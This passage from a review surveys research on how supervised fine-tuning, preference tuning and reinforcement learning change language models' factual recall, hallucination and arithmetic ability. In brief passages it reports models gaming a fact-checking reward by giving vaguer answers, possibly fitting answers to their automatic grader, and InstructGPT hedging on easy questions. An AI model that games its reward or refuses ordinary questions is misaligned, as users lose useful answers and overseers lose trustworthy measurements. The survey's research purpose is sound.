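Fine-tuning on "maybe known" facts gave higher overall accuracy than fine-tuning on highly known ones (43.6% versus 40.5%), mainly because the model got more "maybe known" test questions right. Fine-tuning can therefore also make stored facts easier to recall.

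### Accuracy on facts the model already knew

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on highly known facts held out of the training set. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level and ended at 95.8%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the fall.

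Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended at about 85% accuracy with the unknown facts and 95 to 97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less well. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts dropped from about 64% to 43%.

Training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to under 5%, while the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. Like the earlier finding on "maybe known" facts, this result suggests that developers should not restrict training to the facts a model knows best.

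### Interference with stored facts

New facts may damage old ones because the model stores both in the same parameters. Kaplan and colleagues describe this storage as an associative memory, in which each subject has an internal representation k and each answer has a direction u. When the model learns that a new subject has the answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject changes by roughly

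η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(new) · k(old)]

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor measures how much the representations of the two subjects overlap.

Suppose the model learns that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. If it represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, the same update also raises the score of "Greece" as Milan's country. After enough such updates, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy".

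Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found evidence of interference. They trained small models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the first group, before they had learned much about the second. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a network with an MLP but no attention behaved similarly, which suggests that the damage occurs in the MLPs. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only the MLPs caused almost exactly as much forgetting as training the whole model.

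Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, did find a change in attention. Models they fine-tuned on new facts about invented people attended less to the person's name when producing an answer. Accuracy fell most where attention to the name fell most. The two findings may be compatible, because changes in the MLPs alter the representations that later attention layers use.

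### A learned habit of answering

Schulman's argument concerns a different mechanism, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the fact. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes what this habit would look like. A model that cannot work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its loss by learning what those answers are usually like. It would then rely on that pattern to guess blindly at unfamiliar questions later.

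Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, they were always B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set came closer to guessing evenly among all four letters, while the model trained on the second came closer to guessing evenly between B and C.

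The researchers then used TriviaQA to test whether the answers given to unfamiliar training examples also determine when a model abstains. A model trained on the true answers to all the questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions abstained more instead. When the researchers attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones, so the earlier pattern depended on which questions had that answer in training.

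### Which mechanism causes the forgetting

The experiments by Kang and colleagues explain how a model answers questions it could not answer before tuning, but not why it loses facts it knew. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that a habit caused this loss too, because training on unknown facts about the locations of places also led to errors on unrelated questions, such as who founded an organisation.

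To separate the two explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names such as Bergadena, made by recombining parts of real names, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. A general habit of answering without knowledge should cause the same damage in both cases, but interference should be worse for the realistic names because the model represents them more like real places.

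Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points when the facts used realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they used identifiers. This also counts against a third explanation, that the model runs out of storage capacity, because it had to store a million facts in both cases. The researchers then replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with random characters and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

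| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The steady increase is strong evidence for interference. It does not fully rule out a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only for names that look like places, and the identifiers don't look like places. But such a habit would also have to override facts the model knew well, and the blind guesses in Kang and colleagues' experiments did not override such facts.

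A model can also make errors on unrelated questions without having learned a general habit. When Dang and colleagues reworded their reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. The damage seems to spread mainly through shared words. On current evidence, most of the loss of known facts comes from interference, and habit explains why a model invents an answer when it doesn't know one.

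### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the interference with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format. They saved a frozen copy as the "teacher", then continued training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

loss = prediction loss + λ × KL(teacher, student)

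The KL term measures how far the probabilities of the model being trained, the "student", have moved from the teacher's on the same text. The constant λ, here 1, weights this penalty. The student can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the penalty is larger if it changes the probabilities of other answers more than it needs to.

After 50 epochs, the model answered 90.8% of the held-out questions correctly and had learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 78.0% and 94.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that limited changes to the parameters rather than the output reached at most 83.4% on the held-out questions. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit. The benefit apparently comes from preserving the probabilities of plausible competing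 answers.

If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, training only its attention parameters also works. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this kept accuracy on held-out facts at 93.1%, and the model learned only 1% of the new facts. (An appendix states that training all the attention parameters is not enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts these figures.)

The order of the training data can help too. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then on a smaller set of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on other known facts returned almost to the level of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data worked less well. The final examples did not include the tested facts, so the model must have retained many of the facts it seemed to have lost.

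### Limiting training answers to what the model knows

Developers can also remove facts the model does not know from the training answers. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. Removing unknown facts is harder for long answers than for one-word answers, because a long answer can mix known and unknown claims.

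*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of fine-tuning the base version of Qwen3 4B, using 3,468 prompts with human answers. FLAME (2024) replaces the human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. UNITcut (2025) keeps the human answers but deletes claims that the base model gives a low probability. The paper's new method, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

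Recall Rewrite, also new, tests whether the base model can recall each factual claim in a human answer. Another language model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The other language model then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

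The researchers asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Training answers | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNITcut | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

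These figures imply that Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it halved the number of supported claims and made the model refuse half the requests. UNITcut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it may be better where users need an answer. On a broader test with 500 subjects, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, while refusals rose from 2 to 55.

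The paper also reports a score that treats every refusal as fully correct. On biographies, Recall Rewrite raised this score from 34% to 76%, but more than half of the gain came from refusals.

To test whether unknown claims cause the errors, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers. They held the number of answers and refusals constant, but not the length of the answers. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and the model refused 214 requests. When half the training claims were known, 39.5% of the biography claims were supported and the model refused 13 requests. When none were known, 39.1% were supported and it refused 4.

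The large change in refusals fits the habit mechanism. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the second and third also contained answers that supplied facts the model could not recall. Even a moderate share of unknown claims seems enough to teach the model to supply such facts.

Recall Rewrite had little effect on other abilities. The average score on four general benchmarks fell from 69.8% to 68.9%. The GSM8K score fell from 83.6% to 81.3% because of ordinary reasoning mistakes. The score on an instruction-following test fell from 57.5% to 54.3% because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs ten answers from the base model for every claim.

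### How much applies to ordinary instruction tuning

Most of these experiments repeat short factual questions many more times than ordinary instruction tuning would. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model and found harm only after the point where a developer monitoring accuracy would have stopped training. Stopping early may not always prevent this harm, however. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for a single epoch in which every example of one type of fact, such as birth years, was new. On other facts of that type, its accuracy was 74% lower than that of a model trained on known examples. Part of this gap may be because the model had no known examples of that type to practice on. The test facts were also invented and recently learned, so they may have been easier to disrupt than facts from ordinary pretraining.

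Fine-tuning on more examples can also make a model less accurate, even when the examples aren't repeated more often. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on factual questions. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those fine-tuned on 240. Up to 90% of the parameter changes did not improve the models' knowledge, and undoing them sometimes raised accuracy.

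Kaplan and colleagues' test on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, is closer to normal practice. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples and tested it on 229 facts that the base model knew. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over the first three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. With self-distillation, it ended at 85.2%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered about six fewer questions correctly than the base model, a far smaller drop than in the experiments with thousands of unknown facts.

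## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning do to factual recall

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning make a model more likely to give higher-rated answers, so their effect on factual recall depends on how much the ratings favor true answers.

### Human feedback and made-up content

Early results from OpenAI looked encouraging. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used SFT and RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. On some tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

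In tasks such as summarising, the user supplies a text and the answer should contain only information from it. InstructGPT kept to the text more closely, but that is a different skill from recalling facts without one.

The evidence was weaker for questions asked without a source text. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, except in its smallest version, which did slightly worse. The paper describes the improvement as "about twice as often" in its introduction but as small in its results section. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing so.

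Human feedback can also make a model too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to favour answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the outcome depended on too many factors to predict.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of how well a model avoids false statements when it has no supplied text to work from. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid such statements, using data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. But GPT-4 was also more capable before this training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

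### Rewards for long and confident answers

Raters may prefer a confident false answer, such as one that names Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*).

Length causes a similar problem. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and then applied DPO. The fine-tuned model judged which of its own answers best followed the instructions. They then asked for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim automatically.

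| Model | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| After FLAME's versions of both | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
| Meta's own Llama 2 70B Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

DPO made the biographies 22% longer, and about 70% of the added facts were false. Yet an automatic judge of general helpfulness preferred the model after DPO to the one before it 73% of the time.

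Longer answers added fewer errors on another set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts, where DPO added 6.9 correct facts and 1.0 false facts per answer. Detail seems to add the most errors when the model has learned little about the subject. For example, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew that contained many false facts, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

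FLAME adds a second kind of preference pair for prompts that need a factual answer. A fact-checking program scores four of the model's own answers by their share of correct claims. The researchers pair the best answer, as the chosen one, with the worst, and drop the pair if the two differ too much in how well they follow the instructions. Together with FLAME's changes to SFT, this gave more correct facts and fewer false ones than ordinary tuning, and the general judge rated the two models about equally.

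Preference tuning can increase false facts when the chosen answers don't come from the model itself. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of retrieved documents as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. The chosen biographies were more accurate, but after training the model wrote 34.9 false facts per biography, up from 22.0 for the base model. When both biographies came from the model and a fact-checker picked the better one, the trained model wrote 20.7. The model trained on the retrieval-aided biographies seems to have learned to give more detail than its knowledge could support, as with SFT on unfamiliar facts.

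### Correcting the preference pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, changes the pairs directly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then trains with the loss

−log σ( β × [ gap − λ × d ] )

where the gap is the expression in square brackets in the DPO formula given earlier. The value of d is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. In ordinary DPO, a pair has little further effect on the model once its gap is large. With λ set to 100, pairs that differ in truth keep pushing the two answers apart until the gap approaches 100.

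The researchers applied this method to seven instruction-tuned models. They define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scores below 5 out of 10 for factuality, so the rate does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084, compared with 0.302 after ordinary DPO. Swapping the labels alone gave 0.280 and adding the margin λ alone gave 0.150, so the margin accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO.

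Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, but it left Gemma 2 2B's rate slightly higher than before any of this training (0.116 versus 0.098).

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it scores highly. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which is a more independent check, F-DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Neither test shows that the models recall more facts, because a model can also score better by leaving out doubtful details.

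### Rewarding correct answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested recall more directly in *Beyond Reasoning*. They asked models short questions that each require a single fact and told them to answer without reasoning first. Another model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each answer with the reference, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

To keep the models from learning the test answers during training, the researchers searched the training questions for any that resembled a test question. They used a language model to check whether both were about the same fact, and if so, they removed the test question. They trained the models on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, including Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after each kind of training.

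| Further training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.15% | 63.54% | 23.52% | 5.43% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 29.45% | 62.35% | 29.52% | 5.43% |
| DPO | 30.48% | 64.40% | 24.49% | 5.11% |
| Repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers | 36.70% | 65.21% | 27.75% | 5.52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.39% | 69.89% | 31.44% | 4.74% |

Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on Natural Questions by about 14 points for OLMo 2 7B, 13 for Qwen2.5 7B and 15 for Qwen2.5 72B. Training on one dataset improved accuracy on the others, except SimpleQA. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped very little. But SFT did nearly as well as reinforcement learning on PopQA, so the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT varies with the kind of question.

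Part of the measured gain may come from answers becoming easier to grade. People accepted 56 of 100 answers from before the training and 64 of 100 from after it, a gain of 8 points. The automatic judge accepted 45 and 59 of the same answers, a gain of 14 points. It never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 correct ones from before the training and 5 from after it. The samples are too small to correct the main results, but they suggest that the true improvement is smaller than the table shows.

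All the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so reinforcement learning may also have restored recall that earlier tuning had weakened. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested some of the corresponding base models on TriviaQA with three solved examples. Base Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.5%, about halfway between the tuned model's scores before (49.4%) and after (59.9%) Yang and colleagues' training. Base Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.2%, almost the same as its tuned version before that training. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and graders, but it suggests that restored recall could explain part of Qwen's gain but little of Llama's.

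### How the training moves probability

Yang and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples five answers to each question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five rewards

If one of the five answers is right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer gets an advantage of +2 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.5 and becomes less likely. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This probably explains the failure on SimpleQA, where the models started at 4 to 5% accuracy and almost never received a reward.

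The reward doesn't supply the right answer, so it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. The researchers tested the effect on questions outside the training set using pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. After training, the models did about as well with one or two samples as they had with 16 or 32 before it. With 256 samples, most of the difference between the models before and after training disappeared. Training had therefore greatly raised the probability of right answers that the models could already give, but had added few new ones.

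The researchers also looked at test questions where a model's most likely answer was wrong. Before training, they had sampled 128 other answers to each question and counted how many were right. The more right answers there were, the more likely training was to fix the error.

| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Share of errors fixed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
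| 65 or more | about 84% |

These rates leave out questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. But overall accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points in these three models, so training corrected many more answers than it made wrong.

The hardest training questions, by contrast, were the most useful. For about 18% of the training questions, the right answer never appeared in 128 samples. Training only on such questions gave about 83% of the gain from training on the full data. Training only on questions with 3 to 64 right answers gave 70%, and on those with 65 or more, 31%. These percentages come from separate training runs on equal numbers of questions, so they are not expected to add up to 100%.

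An answer missing from 128 samples may still turn up during training. A model that gives the right answer 1% of the time has a 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%, chance of never giving it in 128 attempts. Training goes through the questions eight times with five attempts each, so the model has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, chance of giving the right answer at least once in those 40 attempts, even if it does not improve in the meantime. Once the answer appears, its large advantage makes it more likely to appear again. Easy questions teach the model less because all five attempts are often right.

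This explains how the model learns the training answers, but not why training on some facts improves recall of others. Yang and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens recall in general, but they do not identify what changes inside the model.

### Recall with reasoning

Ma and Hewitt used a similar reward but let the model reason before answering. Training GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 60.1% to 70.0%, while SFT on the model's own successful reasoning reached 63.8%. Accuracy also rose on Natural Questions, from 30.7% to 34.9%. The change on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. The share of TriviaQA answers that matched the reference exactly rose by 27 points, so the model also learned to write its answers in the expected form.

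The reasoning did not look clearly better. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just stated the right answer earlier. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the training can improve recall without any written reasoning.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, argue that reasoning models are better at finding a path to a stored fact. When asked what the medical code 57.95 stands for, a reasoning model first recalled the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, replacing a urinary catheter. An ordinary tuned model tried to name the procedure straight away and got it wrong.

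On multiple-choice questions about such codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy, R1 scored 79.2% and V3 scored 71.7%. Most of the original gap therefore came from how V3 searched for the answer, not from missing knowledge. The two models also differ in other parts of their tuning, so the gap does not show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

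A second experiment isolates that effect better. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions it had failed, whose subjects and answers never appeared together in a large text corpus. They then tested it on facts that appeared often in the corpus but that it had also failed to recall in three attempts. The training and test questions covered different relations, such as occupation or place of birth. Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0% to 10.1% after reinforcement learning, but only to 0.96% after SFT. The starting score is zero because they chose questions the model had failed, so a few of the later successes may be luck.

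They also tested which part of reinforcement learning matters.

| Training | Accuracy on the test facts |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers sampled once | 2.40% |
| SFT on correct answers, sampled again for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO with answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with answers sampled again for each pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO with answers sampled again before every update | 10.1% |

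Training on fresh answers accounted for most of the gain, and penalising wrong answers added little. Yang and colleagues concluded that both matter, because repeated SFT on correct answers did much worse than GRPO in their experiments. But they collected new answers for SFT only once per pass through the data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### When reasoning models make more false claims

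Developers mostly train reasoning models on mathematics and code, so the reward does not depend on recalling facts. Yao and colleagues compared several of these models with non-reasoning versions, and the results varied with how the models were trained. DeepSeek-R1, which went through supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning as well as reinforcement learning, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Three other models that went through both stages also improved slightly.

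Models that went straight to reinforcement learning mostly did worse than their base models. On TriviaQA, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 64.1% to 58.5%. Five models given only SFT on a stronger model's reasoning also lost accuracy on average over the two tests. A version of Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, falling from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA.

Yao and colleagues describe lower accuracy as more hallucination, but they did not count wrong answers and abstentions separately. Some of the models got stuck repeating the same line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning, so not all of the drop in accuracy came from failing to recall facts. The researchers also used other tuned models as the baseline for most models that went through both stages, but base models for those that went through only one.

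Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also report that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucinations. They attribute this to unstable training updates, the randomness that exploration requires, and a tendency to settle on wrong solutions. Their remedy checks each reasoning step against supplied evidence and adjusts the training signal for that step's tokens. It reduced hallucinations in Qwen2.5 and Llama models and made them better at mathematics.

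A reward for long answers must measure more than factual accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), models at Meta that were rewarded only on automatic fact-checking raised their scores by giving less detailed or less relevant answers. Rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance together cut the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests and increased detail by 23%.

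The best-known warning involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its system card compares o3 and the smaller o4-mini with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. A later table by Kalai and colleagues shows that OpenAI's "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA is the share of all questions answered wrongly. If the rate means the same on PersonQA, the questions answered neither correctly nor wrongly are abstentions.

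| Model on PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The hallucination rate, measured as wrong / (wrong + abstained), rose from 30% to 80%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, but said the cause needed more research. Both models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so that alone does not explain the difference. On SimpleQA the change was much smaller, from 44% of answers wrong for o1 to 51% for o3.

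Later OpenAI models reversed part of this increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained GPT-5 specifically to make fewer false claims when relying on its own knowledge. Without web access, the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. The difference was larger in long answers, such as biographies and detailed explanations, where GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, even without browsing.

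The smaller reasoning version of GPT-5 got 26% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 75% for o4-mini, mainly because it answered less often. It also got slightly fewer right (22% versus 24%).

Progress since then has not been steady, according to figures that the website Aigazine attributes to the GPT-5.2 system card. On prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, 7.3% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

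## What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning do to arithmetic

Reinforcement learning can improve factual recall when it rewards factual accuracy, but developers more often use it to reward correct mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI has published its models' scores after each tuning stage, so readers can compare how the same training affects factual recall and mathematics.

### Scores after each stage

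In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a very similar recipe for the institute's own OLMo 2 models. Both recipes use SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers after each stage. PopQA tests factual recall, GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

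| Model | PopQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 12.7 → 12.3 → 12.9 | 52.1 → 59.0 → 68.3 | 13.2 → 14.1 → 20.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23.6 → 23.5 → 23.2 | 74.6 → 82.6 → 85.1 | 25.3 → 30.3 → 32.5 |
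| OLMo 2 13B | 29.4 → 29.0 → 28.8 | 76.3 → 82.3 → 87.4 | 29.5 → 35.2 → 39.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 35.4 → 36.4 → 37.5 | 78.4 → 85.7 → 87.6 | 35.9 → 46.8 → 49.7 |

All seven models improved at mathematics between the end of SFT and the end of RLVR. Their GSM8K scores rose by 2 to 16 points and their MATH scores by 4 to 14. Factual recall hardly changed, with PopQA scores moving by at most 2.1 points in either direction.

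These scores do not show that recall is harder to improve than mathematics. The OLMo 2 models went through RLVR on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two of the three benchmarks, but were not rewarded for recalling obscure facts like those in PopQA. When Yang and colleagues rewarded correct facts, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points. The OLMo 2 models were also prompted to write out their reasoning on both mathematics benchmarks but not on PopQA.

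DPO accounts for much of the improvement, although it involves no check that answers are correct. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated answers from 20 models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions, and the highest-rated answer was used as the chosen answer. Correct solutions were presumably chosen over incorrect ones in most cases.

The gain depends on the preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares eight sets of preference pairs, each used to train the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after SFT. The model's GSM8K score rose from 62.8% to between 65.0% and 78.1%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 60.6% and 61.9%. The starting GSM8K score is 12 points below the one in the table for the same model, so GSM8K scores from different set-ups are not comparable. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), DPO slightly lowered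 the GSM8K score of a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on Tülu data but clearly raised its MATH score.

Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on solutions from Qwen3 32B made their Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. The same solutions improved the model when used as the chosen answers in DPO, with solutions from a much weaker model as the rejected ones.

Much of a model's mathematical ability also comes from the end of base training, before any of these stages. After its main pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model solved 28.5% of a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. After a short further run on data that was 35% mathematics, it solved 63.5%. Its MMLU score rose from 59.8% to 60.1%.

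### Written steps

SFT teaches models to write out their working without being told to. About 36% of the SFT prompts for Tülu 3 are mathematics problems, most of them with multi-step solutions written by GPT-4o.

Take 347 × 68, which is 23,596. The answer combines six products of single digits, with carries of 5, 7 and 5 out of the units, tens and hundreds columns. A model that answers at once and writes three digits per token has to produce "235" after a single pass through its layers, so it must work out the carry into the hundreds before it has written anything. A model that writes out its steps can do this instead:

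347 × 8 = 2,400 + 320 + 56 = 2,776

347 × 60 = 18,000 + 2,400 + 420 = 20,820

2,776 + 20,820 = 23,596

Each step of a written-out calculation is a small product or a short sum, close to what models can already do in one forward pass. Once a result is in the text, attention can copy it into the next step, and the model runs another forward pass for each token it writes.

The drawback is that the model must now get nine calculations right, six products and three sums. If each has a 1% chance of error and the model corrects no mistakes, it gets the final answer right 91% of the time.

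The OLMo 2 team therefore also trained the model on single steps. They added 11 million tokens of bare arithmetic, such as "77 * 14 = 1078", to the last part of base training and found that this greatly reduced mistakes within individual reasoning steps. To improve planning, they used 7,924 GSM8K problems with all the numbers replaced, hoping the model would learn which calculations a story requires and ignore the rest. Calculation errors and wrong plans may thus need separate remedies, and a higher GSM8K score does not show which of the two has become rarer.

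The format of the training solutions also matters. When the team trained on millions of word problems with solutions written as computer code, the score on the 200 GSM8K problems fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. When they trained on solutions that another model had rewritten in ordinary language, the score rose to 65.5%. The second run used about twice as many tokens, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

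Training on long reasoning helps even a model that later answers without it. Ettinger and colleagues trained an early version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct answers, from a checkpoint fine-tuned on long reasoning and from one without that stage. The model scored 91.1% on GSM8K and 65.9% on MATH with the long-reasoning stage, compared with 87.6% and 60.3% without it.

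An arbitrary fact has no such breakdown into easier steps, and questions with checkable answers are harder to come by than in arithmetic.

### New ability or more reliable answers

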